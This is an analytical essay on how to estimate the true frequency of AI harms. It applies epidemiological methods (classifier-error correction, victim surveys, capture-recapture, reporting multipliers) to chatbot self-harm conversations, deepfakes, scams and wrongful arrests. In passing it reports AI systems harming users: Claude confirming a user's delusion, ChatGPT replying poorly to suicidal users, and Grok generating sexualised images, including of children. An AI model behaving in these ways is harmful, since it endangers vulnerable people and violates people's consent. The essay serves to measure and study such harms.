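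The federal reports also give a rough idea of how much the AI Incident Database misses. Abraham and colleagues based their rate per mile on 39 incidents from the database, which cover a similar period to the 977 incidents in the federal data. Even if all 39 were among the 977, the database would have only 4 percent of them. If all 39 were among the 159 crashes serious enough to report to the police, it would have 25 percent of those. Both figures are probably too high, because the 39 may include driver-assistance incidents and events that weren't crashes.

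These totals can't show how strongly severity affects inclusion, because nobody has matched the individual incidents. The severity ratings that Abraham and colleagues used don't help either, because they came from a field about national security impact, which a fatal car crash may not affect. Of the database's 75 incidents, 72 were rated negligible or minor, three substantial and none severe. Taken at face value, these ratings would give a severity share of zero, although the list includes fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018.

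Matching the records would take a lot of work. Teoh and colleagues say their method of reading every report is already unsustainable. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports of crashes involving automated driving systems each year, more than three times the number of records in Teoh and colleagues' three and a half years of data.

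## Can sampling of use do what antibody surveys did?

Most AI products have no public equivalent of the crash reports and mileage data for self-driving cars, so researchers need another way to find unreported harms. Antibody surveys found unreported infections during epidemics, because a random sample is no more likely to include a severe infection than a mild one.

Researchers can try something similar with AI by sampling people's conversations with a chatbot, what an AI system posts publicly, or the people it may have harmed.

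### Samples of conversations

Normally only the company that runs a chatbot can draw a random sample of its conversations. There are too many for people to read, so the company uses an AI classifier to label them.

The best-known result is from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's active users in a given week show explicit signs that they may be planning or intending suicide. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025, so that would be almost 1.3 million people a week.

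The figure is hard to convert into other units. The yearly share of users could be anywhere from 0.15 percent, if the same people showed these signs every week, to 7.8 percent (52 times 0.15), if different people did each week. OpenAI also gives a share of messages, 0.05 percent, but that includes implicit signs. The post doesn't give the sample size or the classifier's error rates.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published more about its method. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem, found in 0.076 percent of conversations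 (about 1,100), was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

The first model passed almost 90 percent of the relevant conversations to the second and dropped the rest. It also removed conversations in which the user had malicious intentions, so the study can't measure scams or fakes, which are common in the incident databases.

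More than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. But the scale has only four levels, and a conversation that a human called moderate and the model called severe would count toward that figure. If moderate conversations are much more common than severe ones, rating even a small share of them as severe could inflate the severe rate considerably. The study's confidence intervals are narrow because the sample is huge, and they don't account for these errors.

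### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Two numbers describe how often a classifier is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. The share of all conversations or users that it flags is therefore:

Flagged share = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving for the true prevalence gives a correction that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

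True prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that 0.15 percent of a million users show signs of suicidal planning, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent. It flags 1,200 of the 1,500 people who show the signs. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 998,500, which is about 1,000 people. Of roughly 2,200 flags, 45 percent are false. The flagged share is 0.22 percent, and the formula correctly turns it back into 0.15 percent:

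(0.0022 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0012 / 0.799 = 0.0015

This works only if the analyst knows the specificity very precisely. Here is what the same flagged share of 0.22 percent would imply under other assumptions, with sensitivity still at 80 percent:

| Assumed specificity | False flags per million users | Estimated true prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.28% |
| 99.95% | about 500 | 0.21% |
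| 99.9% | about 1,000 | 0.15% |
| 99.8% | about 2,000 | 0.03% |
| 99.7% | about 3,000 | below zero |

The last row is impossible because the classifier would have more false flags than total flags. Sensitivity matters much less here than specificity. With specificity at 99.9 percent, lowering sensitivity from 80 to 60 percent raises the estimate only from 0.15 to 0.20 percent.

Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of human labelling. If people checked 10,000 ordinary conversations and found ten false flags, the 95 percent confidence interval for specificity would run from about 99.8 to 99.95 percent. The estimated prevalence could then range from about 0.05 to 0.21 percent. This was less of a problem for Spain's antibody survey because 5.2 percent of the participants had antibodies. At that prevalence, only about 2 percent of the positive results would be false for a test with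 the error rates in the example.

In a footnote, OpenAI similarly compares its problem to testing for a rare disease and says it must accept some false positives. It doesn't say whether it corrected the 0.15 percent for them. If that figure is the raw share flagged and the classifier has the error rates in the example, the true prevalence is 0.06 percent.

One way around the difficulty is to filter the reports first. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used an AI model to find harm to pregnant women and fetuses in police crash reports, warns that the correction becomes meaningless when only about one report in a thousand is a true case. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports that an initial filter had picked out, 78 percent of which were true cases. This means the correction can't recover any cases the filter missed.

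A classifier can also miss most of the cases it is meant to detect. The automated judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, so the formula had nothing to correct. The study concludes that a flagged rate near zero from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate. When sensitivity is this low, the formula divides by a small number, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the corrected estimate then becomes unstable.

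Analysts must also estimate the classifier's error rates from representative conversations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends checking the classifier on a subset drawn by the same random method as the main sample. If analysts instead use a convenient set of examples that are harder or easier to classify than usual, the correction will be wrong.

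A classifier may find the worst conversations more easily than milder or more veiled ones. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, when ChatGPT fails to block something it should have blocked, it is usually because a classifier underestimated how severe it was. Even in a random sample, detection still depends on severity if the tool that reads the sample has the same weakness.

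### The chatbot self-harm estimate

Mengesha and colleagues also base their estimate for American conversations about suicide and self-harm on OpenAI's 0.15 percent. They estimate that these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025 and poor replies from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share of poor replies fell from 60 to 33 percent.

The first pair of numbers comes from ChatGPT's weekly users, the roughly 18 percent of them who are American, and ChatGPT's share of traffic to AI chatbots. Together, these give about 34 million American users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. Multiplying each week's users by 0.15 percent and adding up the weeks gives the yearly totals.

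The method assumes that the 0.15 percent was the same in early 2024 as in October 2025, so the tripling of relevant conversations reflects only growth in users. Any topic with a constant share would show the same increase. The totals also count each person once for every week in which they show the signs. A total of 12 million could mean 12 million people who each showed them in one week, or about 230,000 who showed them every week of the year. The 0.15 percent also covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the question was about the wider group of people seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

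The share of poor replies is a bigger problem. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 60 percent of replies were poor until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. These figures match OpenAI's test results for successive models. In a test of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI found that 77 percent of replies from the August version of GPT-5 met its standards, compared with 91 percent for the October version.

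OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Applying the test set's failure rate to every conversation about suicide would overstate how often the model fails, just as a case fatality rate calculated from hospital patients, who tend to be the most severe cases, overstates how often a disease kills.

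The effect could be large. If only 10 percent of relevant conversations were as difficult as the test, and the chatbot replied poorly to 60 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest, the overall share of poor replies would be 7.8 percent. There would then have been about 310,000 poor replies in 2024 instead of 2.4 million.

The trend might be accurate even if the level is wrong. If poor replies were always, say, eight times as common in the tests as in ordinary use, that factor would cancel and the share would still fall by 45 percent. OpenAI's data from real traffic give this some support, showing an estimated 65 percent fall in poor replies about self-harm after the update, close to the 61 percent fall in the test. But OpenAI published only the relative change, which would be the same for a fall from 20 to 7 percent as for one from 0.2 to 0.07 percent.

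Test scores and measurements of real traffic don't always change in the same direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the Thinking model scored 95.0 percent on test conversations involving instructions for self-harm, down from its predecessor's 97.9 percent. In early measurements of real traffic, its replies about self-harm and suicide seemed to improve, although OpenAI had low confidence in that result.

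The scores can also shift between publications. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the August model scores 87.4 percent on conversations about self-harm intent and the October model scores 93.3 percent. In the GPT-5.1 document, what appear to be the same two models both score 89.3 percent.

Most of the estimated poor replies for 2025 come from the first seven months. Here is a rough reconstruction, which assumes that the number of users grew in a straight line during the year:

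| Period in 2025 | Relevant conversations | Assumed poor share | Poor replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August and September | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December | 4.3 million | 8% | 0.3 million |
| Whole year | 12 million | 33% | 4.0 million |

The 60 percent is also the least certain input. It represents GPT-4o, the model before GPT-5, and Mengesha and colleagues had no scores for earlier models. They mention that OpenAI gave some results only as charts or relative changes. OpenAI says clinicians found 52 percent fewer undesired answers about self-harm from the October model than from GPT-4o, but a fall from 60 to 8 percent would be an 87 percent reduction.

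If the October model's 8 percent is right and the reduction was 52 percent, GPT-4o's share would have been about 17 percent. Poor replies would then have risen from 0.7 million in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025, while their share would have fallen only from 17 to 14 percent. The 17 percent isn't necessarily better than the 60 percent, because the clinicians and the automated grader may have judged different conversations. But using 17 instead of 60 reduces the fall in the poor share from 45 percent to about 15 percent, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

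Clinicians also don't fully agree on what counts as a poor reply. In OpenAI's reviews, they agreed in 71 to 77 percent of cases. They therefore disagreed in roughly a quarter of cases, about three times the 8 percent of replies estimated to be poor at the end of 2025.

Finally, the estimate applies ChatGPT's figures to rival products, whose share of use grew from about 20 to 40 percent over the two years. Some of those products are companion chatbots popular with teenagers and designed to agree with the user. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rate their confidence as medium. The evidence supports a large rise in use and probably some improvement in replies per conversation, but the figures of 2.4 and 4 million are too uncertain to use as a count of harms.

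### Samples of public output

Outsiders can draw their own sample when an AI system posts its output in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did this with images that xAI's chatbot Grok edited or generated on the social network X around the start of 2026. It randomly sampled 20,000 images from an 11-day period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, were sexualised. Grok had made about 4.6 million images in all, so the group estimated that 3 million were sexualised.

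With a sample this large, chance could move the 3 million by only about 1 percent in either direction. The figure for children is less precise. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and extrapolated to about 23,000, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from chance alone. False flags also matter much more for a rare category. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other images would add about 20 to the 101, unless people checked the flagged images by hand.

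This audit has a numerator and a denominator, and it included images whether or not anyone had complained. It did not measure how many people Grok harmed. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group didn't examine the original photographs or the users' requests, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the images may show people who asked for them or who don't exist, and others may show the same victim many times.

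The total also depends on the definition. The New York Times counted only images of women and estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images over nine days, or 200,000 a day. The campaign group's study, which included men and children, estimated about 270,000 a day.

### Surveys of victims

The closest match to an antibody survey is to ask a random sample of people whether something has happened to them. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) describes household surveys in 11 countries, each with about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17. Researchers asked the children whether anyone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. From the answers, UNICEF estimated that this had happened to at least 1.2 million children across the 11 countries, and in some countries to one child in 25.

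One in 25 is about 40 children in a sample of 1,000. If this were a simple random sample, the confidence interval would run from about 3 to 5 percent, and surveys that visit households in clusters usually have a wider one. That is precise enough to show that the problem is common. The same survey would be almost useless for a harm that affects one child in 10,000, because samples of 1,000 children from each of ten countries would include, on average, one victim in total.

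Surveys also miss cases. A child can't report a fake they have never seen, and some children may not want to tell an interviewer about one they have seen. Surveys may also overcount, since a child may not know whether somebody used AI or ordinary editing software. The sample leaves out children who don't use the internet, although strangers or classmates could still make fakes of them. No survey of victims can include people who have died, so data on the most severe harms must come from another source.

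Even so, surveys can find harms that never reach a newspaper. UNICEF's *Through children's eyes* covers all kinds of sexual exploitation and abuse through digital technology in 21 countries. Less than 1 percent of cases reached the police, a social worker or a helpline, and children told nobody about more than four in ten. If deepfake victims report this rarely, the authorities know of fewer than 12,000 of the 1.2 million. The AI Incident Database has fewer than 2,000 incidents of all types, although one incident can include many victims.

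The data are less useful for trends. The surveys in the larger study took place between 2020 and 2025, according to The Next Web's *UNICEF study finds 60% of online child sexual abuse happens on social*. AI image tools changed so much in those years that a country surveyed early can't be compared fairly with one surveyed late.

Mengesha and colleagues also conclude that incident reports are the wrong source of data for some harms. They recommend surveys for harms common enough to show up in a population sample, such as sexual deepfakes, and company data for private ones, such as conversations about self-harm.

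### What outsiders can check

Companies decide which of their figures to publish. Mengesha and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, Google had not released the share of Gemini users who discuss suicide with it, although Gemini was the second most used chatbot. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave their classifiers, so others can examine their definitions or use them on different data. But the conversations they studied are private, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the count on them.

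Published model scores don't fill this gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) still reports results on challenging examples rather than on a random sample of traffic.

Outsiders who lack access to real conversations can create test conversations. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), researchers at the non-profit Common Sense Media tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. They also set up more than a dozen teenage accounts linked to a parent's account. When the testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, the parents' accounts received no alerts.

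OpenAI disputes the result. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Reuters report, the company said that alerts can take hours to activate after two accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have ended by then. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none received a prompt alert. Only accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations produced any alerts.

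A dozen accounts can reveal a serious fault. If even a fifth of accounts like these produced prompt alerts, 13 in a row without one would happen only about 5 percent of the time. But the test used new accounts and conversations written by adults, and it can't show how many real teenagers are in danger without their parents knowing. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing how often alerts follow such conversations on established accounts, though outsiders would still have to trust its count.

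An independent auditor with access to the raw data could draw the random sample, have clinicians label part of it, and publish the error rates with the result. This would answer most of the objections to the 0.15 percent figure without making anyone's conversations public.

### From poor replies to injuries

Even a perfect sample of conversations would not give a rate of injury. The 0.15 percent is the share of ChatGPT's users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and many of those people would have had such thoughts without the chatbot. The figure could rise because the chatbot made people worse or because more people in distress had started to ask it for help.

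A poor reply is closer to a harm, but it is still only a faulty output. OpenAI counts replies that don't fully comply with its standards. A reply could fail by leaving out a helpline number, which is very different from encouraging someone to die. The number of injuries is a product of three factors:

Injuries = relevant conversations × share with a poor reply × chance that a poor reply leads to injury

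Sampling can estimate the first two. The best available evidence for the third is the incident databases, which have the opposite weakness. Dividing the AI Incident Database's six individual self-harm cases for 2025 by 4 million poor replies gives 1.5 recorded cases per million. If there were only 400,000 poor replies, the rate would be 15 per million. Cases missing from the database would make either figure too low, and injuries the chatbot didn't cause would make it too high.

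Sharma and colleagues tried to get closer to outcomes by looking for signs in conversations that harm had already happened, such as a user regretting having sent a message Claude wrote. They found signs that users had adopted a distorted view of reality in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that users had done something they regretted or that conflicted with their values in 0.018 percent. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because someone who acts on bad advice may never return to mention it.

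Antibody surveys had the same limit because they counted infections, not deaths. Lipsitch and colleagues recommend combining them with an active search for severe outcomes in the same population. Epidemiologists could take death counts from official records, but a death certificate doesn't normally record whether the person had been talking to a chatbot. To estimate the third factor, a company would have to follow up a random sample of users after risky conversations, with their consent, and compare them with similar people who had received better replies or had not used a chatbot.

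## Can missing incidents be estimated from the reports themselves?

Surveys and audits are expensive, and some need the cooperation of the company under study. A cheaper approach would be to estimate the missing harms from existing lists, for instance by scaling up a count or checking how far two databases overlap.

### Scaling up by a reporting rate

If a share r of victims report a harm, the number of victims N is the number of reports C divided by r:

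N = C / r

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate missing incidents for investment scams that use deepfakes. Nobody counts these scams separately, so the team started from complaints to the FBI about "pig butchering", a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. There were about 42,000 complaints in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025. Research by the US Federal Trade Commission suggests that only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles consumer complaints. Multiplying the complaints by roughly 20 to account for this gives about 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

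The 4.8 percent comes from surveys carried out between 2005 and 2017, before deepfake scams were common, and it covers consumer fraud in general. The people who complained about pig butchering in 2025 had lost an average of $117,000. Someone who loses that much is probably more likely to report it than someone who bought a diet pill that didn't work. If a third of victims complained, there were about 186,000 victims rather than 1.24 million. On the other hand, the 4.8 percent counts complaints to any government body, and the FBI receives only some of those. That would make the multiplier too small.

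The losses provide a rough check. If victims who didn't complain lost as much on average as those who did, the total for 2025 would be 20 times $7.28 billion, or about $146 billion. That is hard to believe for one type of scam, so the victims who didn't complain probably lost much less, or there were fewer of them.

It is also unclear how many of the scams used AI. Only about 4,400 complaints about investment fraud in 2025 mentioned AI, and multiplying those by 20 gives 88,000 victims, a fourteenth of the higher estimate. Many victims can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so 88,000 may well be too low. Mengesha and colleagues say they can't determine how many of the complaints fit their question, and they rate their confidence as low.

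Multiplying every type of harm by the same number can't correct the share of harms that are severe, even if it gives the right total. Suppose a list has 500 large losses and 500 small ones, and that victims report 25 percent of large losses but only 2.5 percent of small ones. The true counts are then 2,000 large losses and 20,000 small ones, so about 9 percent of losses were large. Multiplying the whole list by 22 gives the right total of 22,000 but leaves the share of large losses at 50 percent.

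Epidemiologists can avoid this error by using a separate multiplier for each level of severity. Lipsitch and colleagues describe estimating these multipliers at a few closely monitored sites, then applying them to a larger population. An analyst of AI harms would need similar outside data on how often people report harms of each kind.

### Checking how far two lists overlap

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate the reporting rate from the lists themselves. Ecologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. For incidents, let n1 and n2 be the sizes of two databases and m the number of incidents in both. If the second database is a random sample of all N incidents, the share of it that also appears in the first, m / n2, should be about the same as the first database's share of all incidents, n1 / N. Rearranging gives:

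N = n1 × n2 / m

If databases of 300 and 500 incidents have 150 in common, the first contains 30 percent of the second. It should therefore contain about 30 percent of all incidents, which makes the total about 1,000. The two databases have 650 different incidents between them, so about 350 are missing from both.

This works only if being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. A story that appears in every newspaper will probably reach both. Here is an invented example with 1,000 incidents that made the news:

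| | Widely covered | Barely covered | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the news | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| In the first database | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| In the second database | 180 | 320 | 500 |
| In both | 162 | 48 | 210 |
| Estimated total | 200 | 800 | 714 |

The databases are the same size as before, but they share 210 incidents instead of 150, so the formula gives 714 instead of 1,000. Applying the formula separately to each group gives the right answer. An analyst could try this with real data by grouping incidents according to how many articles covered them, though some dependence would probably remain within each group.

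Grouping can't recover harms that never made the news. If the 1,000 incidents were a tenth of all harms, the other 9,000 would have had no chance of entering either database, and the best possible estimate would still be 1,000. This is a serious problem for the real databases because the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database both depend on the news. Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases probably share many of their sources. Capture-recapture would at best estimate how many harms were newsworthy.

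Other errors make the estimate too high. If an analyst failed to recognise 30 of the 150 shared incidents because the databases described them differently, the estimated total would rise from 1,000 to 1,250. Different definitions have the same effect. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found 600 American incidents affecting workers in the OECD monitor from January 2023 to August 2024, 35 percent of which were future threats. A search of the whole AI Incident Database, with no date limit and excluding speculative harms, found 57. Two such lists would have few incidents in common even if neither had missed anything, so the formula would overestimate the number of missing incidents.

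No published study appears to have used capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between lists, on AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 paper about the method but don't apply it. Agarwal and Nene give 905 incidents for AIAAIC and 657 for the AI Incident Database in May 2024. If the two databases had 500 incidents in common, the estimated total would be about 1,200. With 300 in common it would be about 2,000, and with 100 about 5,900. Allmendinger and colleagues had to match incidents across databases to build their collection, but its totals count each incident once, so the overlap can't be calculated from them.

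*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a related method to migrant deaths. It models which reporting systems recorded each incident and how many people died in it, to estimate the incidents that every system missed. A similar model for AI could account for severe incidents being easier to detect. It would work best if at least one list didn't depend on the news, such as court records or insurance claims. The lists still wouldn't be fully independent, because a death is more likely than a small loss to lead to both a lawsuit and a news story.

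### Do stable biases cancel out?

Someone who only wants to know whether AI is becoming more dangerous may not need the number of missing harms. Writing C = E × h × a for two years and dividing one by the other gives:

h2/h1 = (C2/C1) / (E2/E1) / (a2/a1)

The subscripts stand for the first and second year. If a database misses 99 percent of harms in both years, a2/a1 is 1 and the missing harms don't affect the trend. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that "stable sources of bias and uncertainty cancel out", provided the measurement method stays the same.

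The argument is correct for biases that really are stable, but small changes in reporting matter a lot. The AI Incident Database's annual count rose by 55 percent from 2024 to 2025. Suppose that AI use tripled over the same period, as Mengesha and colleagues estimate for chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. The change in harm per use then depends on what happened to the inclusion probability:

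| Change in inclusion probability (a2/a1) | Harm per use in 2025 relative to 2024 (h2/h1) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | +3% |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | −31% |
| 1 | 0.52 | −48% |
| 1.5 | 0.34 | −66% |
| 2 | 0.26 | −74% |

The same count could reflect anything from a steep fall in harm per use to no real change, or a rise if the inclusion probability fell by more than half.

Changes of this size are plausible. For the chatbot conversations, the estimates imply that the inclusion probability rose by a factor of 1.8 to 3.6 in one year. *The Agent Incident Registry* lists media attention, regulation, adoption and researchers' tools as factors that change over time and affect its counts. The OECD found that some themes took up a growing share of its monitor's coverage while others declined or came and went. Some of those shifts may reflect real changes in harm, but it's impossible to tell which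 from the coverage alone.

Data can mislead even when the source seems stable. Mengesha and colleagues looked for trends in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies, using annual reports by the telecoms company Verizon. Recorded data breaches at these companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while those across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They think the fall was probably due to noise and to changes in which organisations gave Verizon data. Someone who assumed the bias was stable would have read the fall as a 57 percent improvement.

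The breach rate in the Verizon data also resembles a case fatality rate. At large companies, 87 percent of recorded security incidents were breaches in the first year and 96 percent in the second, compared with 28 and 34 percent for the sector as a whole. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that large companies deal with most unsuccessful attacks internally, so mainly successful attacks reach Verizon's sources.

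Biases can also fail to cancel when every inclusion probability stays the same. Suppose a database always includes half of severe harms and 1 percent of minor ones. If 10 severe and 990 minor harms occur in the first year, it records about 15. If 20 severe and 980 minor harms occur in the second, it records about 20. The count rises by a third, although the total stays at 1,000, because more of the harms are severe. Calculating separate trends for severe and minor harms would avoid this error.

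### Correcting for delay and publicity

Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for changes in reporting instead of assuming that those changes cancel out. They studied 296 deepfake incidents and the 1,114 reports about them in the AI Incident Database, recorded from March 2017 to September 2025.

The team first corrected for reporting delay. If a share F of reports normally arrives within a given time, dividing the count so far by F estimates the final count. For incidents after 2021, the median delay was one day, and 97.7 percent of incidents had a report within four months. The team therefore adjusted only the last four months, multiplying the newest month's count by up to five.

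A factor of five means that only a fifth of the incidents have been reported. That factor seems too high when the median delay is one day, although five was a maximum and the actual factor may have been smaller. More importantly, the delays come only from incidents that were eventually reported, so this method can predict late reports but not how many incidents will never be reported. It also works poorly if editors later search for old incidents, as they did in Kosovo.

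The team then modelled how many incidents to expect each month:

log(expected incidents) = constant + time trend + search interest + log(exposure)

The time trend was a curve that could bend upwards or downwards. Search interest, measured by the popularity of "deepfake" on Google, stood in for media attention. The team estimated exposure from GitHub stars for eight open-source projects, halving the weight of each star every 24 months.

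An algorithm then searched for lasting shifts in the difference between actual and expected incidents. It found one in March 2022, after which the signal averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean for 43 months. Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfake risk rose permanently. They note that the raw count didn't surge until 2023 and take this as a sign that the model detected the change early.

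There are several reasons to doubt this. The exposure index runs from 10 to 100, so it can grow at most tenfold, even if deepfake use grew more. It leaves out commercial services, and the team chose the eight projects from those popular in December 2025, which favours tools that succeeded later. Search interest is a questionable control because a real wave of harm also makes people search for "deepfake", so controlling for searches could remove part of the harm from the estimate. In the model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88 percent more incidents, but the p-value was 0.121, so the data don't show clearly whether publicity had any effect.

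A bigger problem is that the final signal doesn't measure harm per use. The team calculated it as:

log(actual incidents / exposure) − log(expected incidents / exposure)

Exposure cancels, so the signal is the logarithm of actual incidents divided by expected incidents. The expected number already includes a time trend. If deepfakes became steadily more harmful per use, that trend could absorb most of the increase, leaving the signal close to zero. A positive signal means there were more incidents than expected, but not necessarily that the level of risk is high.

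The date of the shift is also uncertain. In one set of checks, the main break fell in February 2022 when the team halved the weight of stars every 6 or 12 months, and in September 2021 when they used the original 24 months. Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of face-swapping tools such as Roop, but elsewhere they describe Roop as the tool behind a "viral explosion" in 2023.

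Whether the change appears permanent depends on how many breaks the algorithm looks for. When it divides the period into five parts instead of three, the signal rises in January 2023 and, from February 2025, is almost back to its mean. That last part had the most incidents per month, 13.2. Abraham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the risk returned to normal or the exposure index grew faster than the incidents.

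They also report that a change in TikTok's rules in August 2020 significantly reduced deepfake risk. They compared the three months before the change with the three months after, when the database had only about 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so the result is probably based on one or two incidents.

The count gives good reason to think that reported deepfake incidents became much more common, rising from 0.2 a month before mid-2020 to more than 13 in 2025. The corrections don't show how much of this increase came from more use, more harm per use or better reporting. In the later version of the paper, Abraham and colleagues call statistical methods applied to incident databases alone "insufficient".

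### Deciding when to give no answer

Mengesha and colleagues' method includes the option of not estimating a trend. It starts with a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as the harm, and over what period. For wrongful arrests, they ask how many of the people arrested by American state or local police after a facial recognition lead are wrongfully arrested each year because of a facial recognition error.

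The analyst then looks for the best available evidence on harm and exposure. The first choice is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports, then estimates that combine several indirect sources, then expert judgement. If the experts can't agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. The final result takes the lower of the confidence levels for harm and exposure.

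If both years have estimates, the analyst gives each a margin of error. A factor of two, for example, means a 95 percent chance that the true value is between half and double the estimate. A computer draws thousands of random values using these margins and counts how often harm per use rises or falls. When some draws show a rise and others a fall, the method gives any conclusion less weight. With the team's inputs for chatbots, about 82 percent of draws show a fall and 14 percent a rise. The difference, 68 percent, is the total weight for a definite trend, and the other 32 percent counts as unclassifiable.

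This calculation doesn't fully match the argument about stable biases, because it draws the errors for the two years independently. An error that affects both years equally therefore makes the result less certain instead of cancelling. Random errors around the estimates also don't represent a steady improvement in reporting, which pushes the trend in one direction.

Mengesha and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate a trend for wrongful arrests. The AI Incident Database had six matching incidents in 2022, with one victim each, and six in 2024, with an estimated 15 to 71 victims in total. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases in each of those years. The team measured exposure as the share of places where the police have facial recognition. The last survey found 20 percent in 2020, and the team extrapolated this to 24 percent in 2022 and 27 percent in 2024.

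Here is what each count would imply if an analyst used it anyway:

| Source of the harm count | 2022 | 2024 | Change in harm relative to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Civil Liberties Union | 2 | 2 | 11% fall |
| AI Incident Database, low estimate | 6 | 15 | 2.2 times higher |
| AI Incident Database, high estimate | 6 | 71 | 10.5 times higher |

The sources disagree even about the direction, so the decision to abstain was right. The exposure figures are also weak. Police searches with one company's software reportedly doubled in about a year, and a count of places that have the technology would not show that increase. The question was supposed to compare 2024 with 2025, but the harm counts are for 2022 and 2024.

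It took human judgement to see that the counts were too unrepresentative to use, and a fixed rule might not have excluded them. The team's software for searching incident databases reports no trend if either period has fewer than three matches. Wrongful arrests had six in both years, so the software would have reported an increase.

Abstaining can mislead readers, who may take "unclassifiable" to mean there is no evidence of harm. Ten wrongful arrests involving facial recognition had been documented by the end of 2024, and Mengesha and colleagues believe the true number is much higher. They suggest asking experts or requiring the police to disclose more. State and local police carry out most facial recognition searches, but nobody systematically collects their totals. A reporting rule could provide the number of arrests that began with a match, but some people would still plead guilty or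 have their charges dropped without learning that a computer had misidentified them.

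## Where does the comparison with infection break down?

Unlike many AI harms, an infection is one event in one person, and a laboratory test can usually confirm it. Some of these differences only make an estimate less precise, but others can turn an undercount into an overcount or leave an analyst without a denominator for the rate.

### Harms per what?

Epidemiologists can count each infected person once. For AI in hospitals, Santoro's three units (model outputs, AI-assisted decisions and patient encounters) give three rates for the same harms, and they can also rank hospitals differently. Here is an invented example in which ten patients come to harm in each of two hospitals:

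| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 10 | 10 |
| Encounters involving AI | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Model outputs | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Harms per 1,000 encounters | 5 | 10 |
| Harms per 1,000 decisions | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Harms per million outputs | 12.5 | 50 |

Hospital A looks safer per encounter and per output, but Hospital B looks safer per decision because its doctors consult the AI more often for each patient. The rate per output is also easy to manipulate. If Hospital A's software recalculated every risk score twice as often, the rate would halve even though just as many patients were harmed.

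Santoro thinks encounters are the easiest of the three to count from existing data, although they include many in which AI played a trivial part. Hospitals could count decisions if their records marked which ones AI had informed, but most records don't.

Santoro cites an estimate that 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applications, but a harm rate for AI in hiring would need the number of hiring decisions that AI affects. Employers and software vendors don't have to report that number.

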